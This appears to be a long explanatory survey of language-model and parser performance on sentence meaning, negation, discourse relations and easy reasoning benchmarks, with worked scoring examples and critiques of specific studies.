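# Where language models and parsers still fail at sentence meaning, discourse relations and simple stories

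## Background: the tasks, the models and the scores

Machine reading is a branch of natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. Researchers usually test it through separate tasks small enough to score: working out who did what in one sentence, what a negation denies, how two sentences connect, how the parts of a full text fit together, and what happened in a story. A *discourse relation* is the link of meaning between two stretches of text, such as cause, contrast or elaboration. For most of these tasks, people first label a set of texts by hand, and a system's score measures how well its labels match theirs.

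Some of these scores are surprisingly low given what AI systems did in mathematics in 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that Levent Alpöge had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, working with his company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A month earlier, *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (Tomisaki, Mikami and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a more modest task. The model had to name the relations between messages and moves in chat logs, translated from English into Japanese, of two players building something together in the game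 Minecraft. With instructions alone it scored 0.41, where 1 is perfect, while a much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.79.

The comparison is loose because a model other than GPT-5.5 produced the proof. Language models can do well on some linguistic labelling tasks. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 models on nine such tasks in English, including identifying the function of the word "like" in a conversation, and found high agreement with the human labels on several. Still, 0.41 is low for a system of this generation and needs explaining.

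One possible explanation is Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it is fairly easy to get computers to play checkers at an adult level, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which has had far longer to refine sight and movement than abstract thought. Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, applied the idea to language, reasoning that since people understand simple sentences without effort, machines may well have trouble with them. The paradox only weakly supports this. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, claimed only that the difficulty of a task for humans is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for machines, which does not imply that tasks easy for people will be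 hard for machines. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, went further and argued that nobody has ever tested the paradox and that it cannot predict which problems will be hard for AI. Only tests can show whether simple sentences are hard for machines.

### The levels of reading in a short text

> Kim pushed Mary. She fell. The teacher did not see it, so Kim was not punished.

An adult reads this in a few seconds and notices nothing difficult. There is a good deal going on in it, though.

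In "Kim pushed Mary. She fell.", the word order makes Kim the one who pushes. "Mary pushed Kim" uses the same three words to describe a different event, while "Mary was pushed by Kim" describes the original event with the names in a different order. Grammar allows "She" to be either girl, but readers pick Mary because pushes make people fall. If the second sentence were "She apologised", most would pick Kim. So whom the pronoun refers to depends on how the two sentences connect.

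The word "not" occurs twice. In the third sentence it denies that the teacher saw the push and the fall, but both still happened. In the last clause it denies the punishment. A system that detects a "not" but misjudges how much it negates could wrongly conclude that nobody pushed anybody.

The reader has to infer that Mary fell *because* Kim pushed her, so this relation is implicit. The relation between the last two clauses is explicit, because "so" marks it as a result. Words and phrases that mark relations, such as "so", "because" and "however", are called connectives. Even in this easy implicit case, two careful people who may choose only one label will not always choose the same one, because "She fell" gives both the result of the push and the next event in time. The main English corpus of such labels is the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB).

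The parts of the text also form larger groups. The push goes with the fall, the teacher's not seeing goes with the missing punishment, and the two pairs together make up the whole text. Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) represents this grouping as a single tree with a label at every join. The top join is awkward to label here because the second pair both continues the story and comments on how the first event ended for Kim.

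The last example is a question about a story, "Why was Kim not punished?" The answer is that the teacher did not see the push. To work this out by understanding the story, a reader needs two facts that the text leaves out: teachers punish pushing, and they can punish only what they know about. But a program could also find the answer by copying whatever comes before "so". Researchers call such a surface pattern a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right answer without requiring the meaning. Copying would not help a program answer whether the teacher would have punished Kim after watching the whole thing.

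### Language models and parsers

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to estimate which word belongs in a given place. Training stores what the model learns in its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Current models have from about a hundred million to more than a trillion of them. A parser is a program that takes in text and returns a structure. A syntactic parser returns the grammatical structure of a sentence. *Worth Their Weights?* (Gessler and Zeldes, 2026) studies discourse parsers that cut a document into elementary discourse units (EDUs, roughly clauses), group them into larger and larger parts, and label the role of each part. The example text has four EDUs.

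The terms "language model" and "parser" overlap. Modern discourse parsers contain a language model, and a chatbot acts as a kind of parser when someone asks it to write out the structure of a text.

Language models come in two main designs, encoders and decoders. An encoder represents a text by reading it in both directions, so in "Kim pushed Mary. She fell", its representation of "She" can draw on "fell" as well as on "Kim" and "Mary". A decoder generates text from left to right, choosing each word based on the words before it. The familiar chatbots are decoders. Researchers have long preferred encoders for naming discourse relations. *Improving Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Natural Language Explanations from LLMs* (Wang and Wu, 2026) shows one way to use them. The two sentences go into a template with a gap where a conjunction would go. The encoder fills the gap with the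 most likely connective, and hand-written rules turn the connective into a relation. If the encoder put "so" between "Kim pushed Mary" and "She fell", the rules would label the relation as causal.

Gessler and Zeldes tested whether a model's design matters apart from its size and training. They built RST parsers on the encoder and decoder versions of Ettin, a model family in which both versions are trained identically, and scored them on *Wall Street Journal* articles. At one billion parameters, the encoder scored 52.0 out of 100 for the complete labelled tree and the decoder scored 39.6. Greater size can make up the difference, since a decoder with 31 billion parameters scored 55.1.

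All of those parsers were fine-tuned, meaning they were trained further on labelled examples of the task being tested. Wang and Wu, for instance, fine-tuned their system on 12,775 labelled sentence pairs. Prompting does not change the model's parameters. A zero-shot prompt gives the model instructions and usually a list of labels, and a few-shot prompt adds a few worked examples.

The difference can be large. On the Minecraft dialogues, Tomisaki and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 no example, then one fully labelled dialogue, then four, and its score rose from 0.41 to 0.60 to 0.72. The fine-tuned model that reached 0.79 had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 288 dialogues. A good part of GPT-5.5's gain came from Narration, a label for things that follow one another in sequence, on which it scored 0.00 with no example, 0.17 with one and 0.68 with four. The examples probably showed GPT-5.5 when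 these annotators chose Narration over similar labels, rather than teaching it to recognise sequence. If so, the score with no example understates how well the model follows the dialogues.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In *BeDiscovER*, Li and Carenini (2025) compared models with and without this training, all zero-shot on the relation task. On arithmetic with dates and times, the reasoning model GPT-5-mini got 88% right, against 31% for GPT-4o-mini, an older model without this training. On PDTB relation labels, the same two models scored 47 and 31, while the best fine-tuned system, with fewer than 4 billion parameters, scored 79. The two OpenAI models also differ in other ways, so the gains are not all due to reasoning. In a cleaner comparison, raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its relation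 score only from 43 to 47. GPT-5-mini was small even among 2025 models, so its score does not show how well the best systems of late 2026 perform.

### How the scores work

Accuracy, the simplest score, is the share of items on which the system's label matches the reference label that people assigned. It is less reliable when some labels are much more common than others, as they nearly always are in discourse.

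The usual remedy is to score each label separately. Take the label "cause". Precision is the share of the system's "cause" answers that are right. Recall is the share of the true "cause" items that the system found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. If there are ten causes to find and a system answers "cause" only once, correctly, its precision is 1.0, its recall is 0.1 and its F1 is 0.18. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a frequent one. Weighted F1, which Tomisaki and colleagues report, weights each label by how often it occurs.

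Suppose a test has 100 sentence pairs: 80 elaborations, 15 causes and 5 contrasts. System A ignores the text and always answers "elaboration". System B tries to tell the three relations apart. It answers "elaboration" 63 times (60 right), "cause" 26 times (12 right) and "contrast" 11 times (4 right). For "cause", its precision is 12/26 (0.46), its recall is 12/15 (0.80) and its F1 is 0.59.

| | System A | System B |
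|---|---|---|
| F1 on elaboration (80 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| F1 on cause (15 pairs) | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| F1 on contrast (5 pairs) | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| Weighted F1 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

System A has the higher accuracy, although it uses none of the text. Its low macro-F1 reveals the problem. Weighted F1 correctly ranks System A below the other system, but still gives it a respectable-looking 0.71.

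Real test sets are skewed in the same way. In the Minecraft test data, the relation Result occurs 1,765 times, Conditional 13 times and Sequence 6 times. The fine-tuned parser scored zero on both Conditional and Explanation, which has 16 cases, but neither failure noticeably lowered its weighted score of 0.79. The unweighted average over the sixteen relations is about 0.61 for that parser and about 0.55 for GPT-5.5 with four examples. Both systems look much weaker by this measure, though the rarest relations have so few cases that their scores are mostly noise.

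A score can be older than the paper that reports it. Wang and Wu's 2026 comparison covers implicit relations in the PDTB, sorted into four broad classes. Their own fine-tuned system has an accuracy of 73.1% and a macro-F1 of 68.0, compared with 50.2% and 44.1 for ChatGPT. But the ChatGPT figures come from a study published in 2024, so they measure an early chatbot and not the models that now prove theorems.

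Finally, the reference labels can be wrong. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) studied a neighbouring task, choosing the right dictionary sense for a word in context, and scored one fixed set of answers against successively better versions of the labels. The last round of corrections alone raised the language models' scores by 1.7 to 3.8 points and the fine-tuned systems' by 0.3 to 0.7, so some apparent model errors were errors in the labels. Discourse labels may be no more accurate, but corrections of a few points would not explain the gap between 0.41 and 0.79.

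## Who did what to whom in one short sentence

A reader who takes "Mary was pushed by Kim" to mean that Mary did the pushing has confused who pushed whom. If language models often made this mistake, we could trust little of what they did with longer texts. Dentella and colleagues expected models to have trouble here because of Moravec's paradox. They tested this over the winter of 2023–24, and people have argued about the result since.

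### The test by Dentella and colleagues

The test consists of 40 short texts, each with a yes-or-no question. One text reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy, so the right answer is "yes". The texts contain no negation or pronouns. The verbs are common ones such as "hug" and "cook", and each text has three or five people with ordinary first names. Half of the right answers are "yes", so a program that guesses gets about 50%.

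Seven models took the test: ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Falcon, Mixtral, and Google's Bard and Gemini. Each answered every question six times, three times at any length and three times with an instruction to use one word. That makes 1,680 answers. On the human side, 400 native speakers of English each answered 20 of the questions three times, which makes 24,000. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 26,680, a thousand more than these two numbers add up to.)

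As a group, the seven models did no better than chance, but their scores varied so much that the average tells us very little about any one of them. GPT-4 got 83% right, Falcon and Llama 2 got 66% each, and Bard did significantly worse than chance. Dentella and colleagues anticipated the objection that GPT-4 should represent the whole class, and replied that 51 of their 400 participants made no mistakes, whereas GPT-4 made some. But this compares GPT-4 with only the best eighth of the participants, since the other 349 also made mistakes.

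The questions were repeated to check whether the answers were stable. People almost never changed theirs, but the models were much less consistent. Bard, the least stable, gave the same answer all three times on 66% of the questions, and Falcon, the most stable, on 83%. Coin flips would give three identical answers only 25% of the time, so even Bard was not simply guessing. Gemini was stable on 80% of the questions but often wrong. A model that repeats a wrong answer is either misreading the sentence in a consistent way or interpreting the question differently from the people who wrote the answer key.

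Some of the answers were plain misreadings. In one text, Franck reads to himself, and John reads to himself, Anthony and Franck. When asked whether Franck was read to, Gemini wrote at length that nobody could know, partly because the text did not mention what John was reading. That answer is hard to defend under any interpretation of the question. Most of the models also did worse when they could write freely than when they had to answer in one word, while people did equally well either way. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a real understanding of language, perhaps because they have no mechanism for combining the meanings of words.

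### The reply

The linguist Adele Goldberg and three co-authors thought that the study had made people look too good and models too bad. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, gave the same 40 questions to 120 new participants. Half of them saw text and question together. The other half read the text first and could not go back to it once the question appeared. The first group got 85.2% right and the second 73.0%, against about 90% in the original study. With one-word answers, Falcon had scored 76% and GPT-4 81%, so both beat the people who could not reread. OpenAI's newer reasoning model o1 got everything right. (The preprint also calls this model o1-mini, so it is not quite clear which of the two took the test.)

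Goldberg and colleagues call a test without rereading the more natural test of comprehension, since people mostly reread when they have failed to understand. That is reasonable for measuring how easy the sentences are. The drop to 73% shows that they are not easy, which badly weakens the idea that machines were failing at something people do without effort. But a language model still has the whole text available while it answers, so the models should be compared with people who could reread. By that standard, GPT-4 was somewhat behind people and o1 was ahead of them.

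The second complaint is about verbs like "kiss". In one item, the text is "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", and the question is whether Molly was kissed. The expected answer is no. But people who are kissed often kiss back, and the question begins with "In this context", which can lead readers to imagine the scene. Dentella and colleagues noticed this possibility but did not report how much of the test it affects. 40% of the questions are about kissing, hugging, greeting and other things that people usually do to each other. People made more "errors" on these questions in both studies, and so did Bard and Gemini.

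This explains only some of the low scores. A model that missed all of these questions but answered all the ordinary ones correctly would still score 60%. Bard scored below 50%, so it must have got some of the ordinary questions wrong too.

The two sides also disagree about how to mark the longer answers. Two coders working with Goldberg reviewed them and decided that a quarter had received ungenerous or incorrect marks. Their examples only partly support this. Asked whether Mary was kissed, in a text where Mary only kisses others, Mixtral answered yes, partly because she "might have witnessed or joined the act" of Cleo kissing Alice. The reply treats this as a justified answer, which seems generous. Llama 2 gave the required "no" to the same question, but explained that Mary was the recipient of the kisses and therefore was not kissed. That explanation is nonsense, so it is unclear whether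 the answer should count as correct. Dentella and colleagues had been lenient in other ways, accepting long answers that never took a position as long as they contained no clear error. The one-word answers are better evidence because marking them takes the least judgement.

Goldberg and colleagues also tested Llama 2 without asking it to reply. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so they attached the right answer and then the wrong answer to each question and compared the probabilities. Llama 2 assigned the right answer a higher probability on all 40 questions, although it had answered only 66% correctly when asked. So the model had apparently picked up who did what, and the information was lost before the reply. This counts against the claim that models cannot represent such sentences, but it is less reassuring for a user, who sees only the reply.

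The published version, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, March 2026), has a bolder title that now includes the phrase "as well or better than humans".

*Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, December 2025) tests a newer model, OpenAI's o3-mini, on a different skill. All five of the 2024 study's authors worked on it. The model mostly had to judge whether sentences were grammatical and produce ungrammatical ones. It had no trouble with a few questions about whom a pronoun refers to, but it accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which is missing a verb. Goldberg's human participants did better, rating an almost identical sentence only 1.7 on a seven-point scale of grammaticality. The model also accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have",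 which sounds fine until one tries to work out what it means. Goldberg's participants rated a sentence of that kind 4.85, so most people would probably accept it too. Neither result shows whether models know who deceived whom, and o1's perfect score is still the best evidence on that.

### Events inside larger sentences

Understanding who did what includes working out whether it happened. "Kim regrets that she pushed Mary" implies that Kim pushed Mary, but "Kim dreamed that she pushed Mary" does not. Linguists call expressions like "regret" presupposition triggers, because a speaker who uses them takes for granted that the event happened.

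Basmov, Yoav Goldberg and Tsarfaty tested such cases in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models* (2023). Models of the time, including ChatGPT, did only moderately well on inferences most people would find trivial, such as concluding from "Kim pushed Mary" that somebody pushed Mary. The researchers then put the first sentence inside a larger one that either preserved the inference, as "regret" does, or cancelled it, as "dream" does. The models tended to give the same answer in both cases. This looks like a more serious failure than the one over kissing, because "regret" clearly implies that the push happened and "dream" clearly doesn't. But the models tested predate reasoning models, so we can't infer from this result how the systems of late 2026 would perform.

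### Sentences that people find hard

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) is a larger and more recent comparison. It tests 31 models on seven types of difficult sentence, which psychologists chose because people misread them. Each difficult sentence has a plain version with the same question. The paper appeared at the main conference on computational linguistics in July 2026, but its newest model is GPT-5, from August 2025.

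Four of the seven types are garden-path sentences, which at first mislead the reader about their structure. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers take the deer to be what the man hunted, and then find that "ran" has no subject. In "The chef hired last month worked overtime", they take the chef to be the one who hired somebody. Two other types strain memory, either by nesting clauses or by using two similar nouns. The last type contains several negatives.

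The human participants worked under harder conditions than the models, which had the whole sentence available. The participants saw the words one at a time, for half a second each, and had five seconds to answer a question, with late answers counted as wrong.

| Example of the difficult sentence | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, low effort, plain version | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
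| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 13% | 32% | 27% | 87% |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | 30% | 45% | 53% | 92% |
| The complex houses married soldiers. | 19% | 45% | 80% | 81% |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | 42% | 65% | 98% | 94% |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | 32% | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | 37% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
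| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | 28% | 83% | 94% | 82% |

In the paper's abstract, GPT-5 scores 46.8% on garden-path sentences. This is its average on the first four rows at the lowest reasoning effort that Amouyal and colleagues used. At high effort, it averages about 88% on the same rows. Anyone who quotes the 46.8% as a limit of the technology should also quote the 88%.

Even the low-effort figure mixes misreadings with sensible guesses, and the plain versions help to separate the two. One plain version is "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which cannot lead anybody down a garden path. GPT-5 nevertheless did slightly worse on plain sentences of this type than on the difficult ones, and people got only 19% of the plain ones right. The problem is the question, "Did the man hunt the deer?", for which the answer key has "no". The sentence leaves open what the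 man was hunting, but most readers will assume it was the deer. In another item, a chef stirs while the soup boils over, and the key again has "no" for whether he was stirring the soup. As in the kissing example, the low score mostly reflects a sensible guess that the test does not allow.

By contrast, GPT-5 got 65% on difficult sentences with phrases like "the chef hired last month" and 98% on the plain versions, which say "which was hired". The gap was just as large for sentences like "The complex houses married soldiers", where "houses" is the verb. At low effort, GPT-5 did misread a fair number of these sentences, and some of its mistakes were about who did what to whom. More reasoning fixed most of these errors. GPT-5 had almost no trouble at either setting with sentences that have nested clauses and similar nouns, though these seem like the hardest test of keeping track of who is who.

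Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that garden paths are special because the reader must discard a wrong interpretation, whereas the memory-straining types only require more memory, which models have. This could well explain the chef example, but not the deer example, because its plain version has no wrong interpretation to discard.

Comparing the difficult and plain versions also shows that only models of middling strength have recognisably human difficulties, because weak models do badly on both versions and strong ones do well on both. On the sentences with similar nouns, the smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got 52% of the difficult ones and 51% of the plain ones right, which is guessing. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen got 77% and 87%, so it had more trouble with the difficult structure, much as people do. GPT-5 got 100% of both. This may be why *When the LM misunderstood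 the human chuckled* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, found that stronger models behaved more like people. The models it tested may have ranged only from weak to middling. Extra reasoning also helps only when a model is strong enough. It raised GPT-5's average over all seven types by about 24 points and lowered the smallest Qwen's by about 26.

### What the strongest models get wrong in 2026

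Lists of easy questions that chatbots get wrong have been popular for years. *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* (2024) is an early example, with questions on logic, space and language. Such lists are hard to use as evidence about reading because they combine several kinds of mistake. A model that outputs a number 30 times instead of the requested 31 has interpreted the request correctly but miscounted. One that predicts an ice cube will survive in a frying pan has interpreted the sentence correctly, but either lacks enough information about frying pans or failed to use it.

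SimpleBench mostly tests for this second kind of mistake, a lapse in practical sense, though it also includes some trick questions. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes a test of 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each. Each model takes the test five times, with instructions to pick the most realistic answer. An early reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 41.7%, and by late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the table with 76.4%. The benchmark's introduction, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, reports 83.7% for people and 81.9% for Claude Fable.

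Its title is now out of date. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a software company's summary of the table as of 8 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%. These scores may not mean that models have overtaken people, because the human figure comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each and could easily be off by five points in either direction. The safest conclusion is that the best models are now about as good as an ordinary person on these questions. Two years earlier, the best models got most of them wrong.

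The most useful recent collection for telling the kinds of mistake apart is *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026). In October 2025 the team asked students on a graduate AI course in Lausanne for questions that are easy for people but that the best chatbots got wrong. After cleaning, 235 questions remained, many of them about pictures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, got 84% of the text-only questions right. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the leading models when the students wrote the questions, got 71% and 60%. Because the students were looking for failures, GPT-5.5 would score higher on a normal selection of easy questions.

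Santelmo and colleagues sorted the questions by the skill they require. In the language and knowledge group, GPT-5.5 faced 52 questions:

| Skill | Questions | GPT-5.5 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Handling letters and exact repetition | 32 | 82% |
| Knowledge of the world and common sense | 13 | 81% |
| Not being misled by irrelevant context | 7 | 100% |

About 70% of its errors in this group were therefore on tasks such as repeating "12341234" exactly 31 times or ending a sentence with a given letter. These tasks have very little to do with meaning. They are hard for models because models process text in chunks that are usually longer than one letter. Nobody measured how well people do on these questions, and typing a number 31 times without a mistake is probably harder for people than the students assumed.

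The seven questions about misleading context come closest to testing whether a reader understands what a text says. One changes a familiar puzzle in which someone in a dark room takes socks from a drawer that holds three colours, and has to take four to be certain of a matching pair. In the changed version, the person turns on the light first, so they can see the socks and need to take only two. A reader who still answers four has recognised the original puzzle and missed the change, which chatbots had a reputation for doing. GPT-5.5 answered all seven questions correctly on all four attempts.

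Seven questions is a small sample, and a model can still get a changed riddle wrong for other reasons. For example, Santelmo and colleagues class "What has no holes and holds water?", a reversal of the old riddle about a sponge, as a question about world knowledge, and GPT-5.5 missed about a fifth of the questions in that category. They tested no Claude models, and GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's best. The old problem was still easy to find in smaller models. Qwen3-Next, an open model with 80 billion parameters from September 2025, got only half of the misleading-context questions right.

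## Negation in short sentences

In the reversed sponge riddle, the word "no" rules out the sponge and allows buckets and bathtubs as answers. To understand a negation like this, a reader has to find its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. Scope can be unclear even to people. "Kim did not push Mary because she was angry" can mean either that Kim did not push Mary or that Kim pushed her for some other reason.

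The reader also has to work out what remains true. "An animal that is not an amphibian" is still an animal, so the phrase fits a dog but not a chair. People often infer more than the words state. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) gives the example "John wasn't famous prior to his TV appearance", which suggests that the appearance made him famous.

Early language models mostly ignored negation. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, found that BERT, an early encoder, always gave the true ending a higher probability than a false one in simple sentences like "A robin is a ...", but never did so in sentences like "A robin is not a ...". Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found that BERT completed "Birds cannot ..." with "fly". After they fine-tuned it on labelled examples, it separated true from false sentences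 perfectly.

### Scores that move the right way but not far enough

Some newer models still fail in much the same way. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside six open models with about 7 billion parameters each. All six are base models, trained to continue text but without the further training that makes a chatbot.

The test has 162 questions in four wordings, which makes 648 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the positive prompt is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", and the negated prompt has "not" in place of "indeed". The expected next word is "frog" for the positive prompt and "dog" for the negated one. The model gets a prompt right if it scores the expected word above the other one.

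These scores are called logits. Before a language model picks the next word, it gives every word it knows a logit, and a formula then turns the logits into probabilities. For two words a and b after a prompt P, the logit difference is

Δ(P; a, b) = logit of a − logit of b

If the difference is above zero, a is more likely than b, and e raised to the difference gives how many times more likely. Here is an invented case:

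| Prompt | Logit of "frog" | Logit of "dog" | "dog" minus "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a | 9 | 3 | −6 |
| An animal that is not an amphibian is a | 7 | 6 | −1 |

With "indeed", the model assigns "frog" about 400 times the probability of "dog". With "not", the ratio falls to 2.7. This change is in the right direction, but "frog" is still more likely, so the model will still produce the false statement that a frog is not an amphibian.

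Zhou and colleagues therefore used two measures. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right word wins. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which the difference is higher with the negation than without it. The invented case counts as a failure on accuracy and a success on sensitivity. The real models showed this pattern very often (all figures in %):

| Model | Positive prompts right | Negated prompts right | Sensitivity | Negated prompts right with late attention off |
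|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

The high sensitivity figures in that column do not prove that the models work out what "not an amphibian" means. The difference would also rise if "not" only made a model less sure of "frog", without pointing it towards another answer. Examining what happens inside the models gives better evidence.

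Snapshots of OLMo 2 from different stages of its training suggest that the scores near 50% are not plain guessing. The model's accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on and then partly recovered, apparently because it had first learned to produce the associated word whether or not there was a "not" in front. In *This is not a Dataset*, García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) suggest that the correction comes slowly because "not" does little to predict the other words in a sentence, so training on next-word prediction does little to teach it.

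### How the models build "not an amphibian"

A language model processes a text in layers, 32 of them in the Llama model. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later positions. The model predicts the next word from the information that has reached the last position.

This machinery could handle "an animal that is not an amphibian" in two ways. It could raise the scores of all animals and then lower the scores of amphibians, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression. Or it could build a separate representation of "not an amphibian" that raises the scores of mammals and other animals that fit, which they call construction.

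In Llama 3.1 and Mistral, the early layers carry "not" to the position of the word it negates. By layer 4 of Llama, a simple statistical test at that position could detect almost perfectly whether the prompt contained a negation. Attention heads in the middle layers, around layer 14, then carry the combined concept of "not" and the word to the last position. Disabling these heads sharply reduced accuracy.

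To see what these heads contribute, the researchers converted their output directly into words. For "not a gas", the output favoured "solid", and for "not near the ocean", it favoured "inland". They found such words for more than 80% of the prompts, which suggests construction. For just over 30%, the negated concept was among the words that the heads pushed down most, which suggests suppression. The count is generous, because a prompt qualified if one fitting word appeared among the top ten in any of nine layers, and another language model judged which words fit. Still, if "not" only lowered the model's confidence, it would be hard to explain why the output favoured "solid".

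Models still often answer "frog" because other heads, slightly later in the network (around layer 17 in Llama), promote the word that usually goes with the concept, regardless of the negation. Zhou and colleagues switched off these shortcut heads by letting the last position draw only on itself and on the first position in the text, which holds no content. When they did this for every layer from a certain point onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%, and accuracy on positive prompts barely changed.

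Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models can process negation but that other mechanisms override it. Their results only partly support this. Switching off the late heads removed between a fifth and two fifths of the errors, but the models still answered about a third of the negated prompts wrongly. The gain is also slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts on which they measured it, though a more selective method might correct more errors. Some errors may also depend on the particular answer words, since accuracy improved greatly when the researchers averaged over several right and several wrong answers.

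These results don't measure how well a current chatbot understands "not". In this test, a base model must answer in a single pass by predicting the next word of a sentence. A reasoning model given the same item as a question can first write that frogs are amphibians and then choose a different answer. In Amouyal and colleagues' test, GPT-5 did far better than people on the sentences with several negatives.

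### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Newer chatbots can still mishandle "not" in a direct question. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" They counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated version.

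Averaged over the six benchmarks, the best of eight models, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, repeated its answer in 37% of cases, and the worst, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, did so in 71%. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. On the four benchmarks that use only text and no pictures, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 45% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 58%.

"Madrid" is wrong as an answer to the question as written, but the question is strange. Almost any place name would be correct, and it is hard to imagine why anybody would want one, so a chatbot could reasonably treat the "not" as a typo. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but deliberately did not require them to be natural. Without a human score on the same questions, it is hard to say how many of the repeated answers are misreadings.

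There is some evidence that the smaller open models' failures are more than charitable readings. Yoon and colleagues examined the internals of four of these models and found that "not" causes three changes. Attention heads that fetch the original answer, "Madrid", become weaker. Heads that carry the type of answer, a city, become stronger. Other components raise the score of a favoured answer of that type, such as "Paris". All three changes also occurred when the model went on to repeat its original answer, but they were weaker, so negation had the right effect but not enough of it, as in the invented frog example. In Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, one head's attention to the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain", fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded and from 38% to 17% when it failed.

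This process never checks the model's default answer against the answer that the question excludes. A model that defaults to Paris when asked for a city will therefore have particular trouble with "What is not the capital of France?", and models did repeat the original answer more often in such cases. They also repeated it more often when they were more confident of it, whereas a person who is certain of the capital should find it easier to name something else.

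Yoon and colleagues trace the errors to a weak negation process, whereas Zhou and colleagues attribute them to separate heads that compete with it. Both could be right, since the two groups used different kinds of model and different questions. "Not a gas" has natural counterparts in "solid" and "liquid", which a model can construct, but "not Madrid" has no obvious counterpart. Neither explanation accounts for all the errors. When Yoon and colleagues artificially strengthened the changes in failed cases, the model changed its answer in only 42% of them.

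Larger models now seem to handle negation better. The share of answers that changed under negation was 39% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, 47% for the 12-billion version and 63% for the 27-billion version. But in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) found that larger versions of GPT-3 tended to do worse on negated prompts.

Training also helps, though it can produce misleading scores. Yoon and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma on one of the benchmarks, using a method that requires a larger shift when the model is more confident in its original answer. The share of changed answers on the other five benchmarks rose from 47% to 85%, with almost no loss of general ability. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 87%, but largely because the model fell back on a few stock answers. For example, a model that answers "Paris" to every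 question about a city will pass nearly all of them without understanding the negation.

### "Unhappy" and "not happy"

English can also negate a word with a prefix or suffix, as in "unhappy" or "careless", which linguists call affixal negation. It does not always mean the same as "not". Somebody who is not happy may feel nothing in particular, whereas somebody who is unhappy feels bad.

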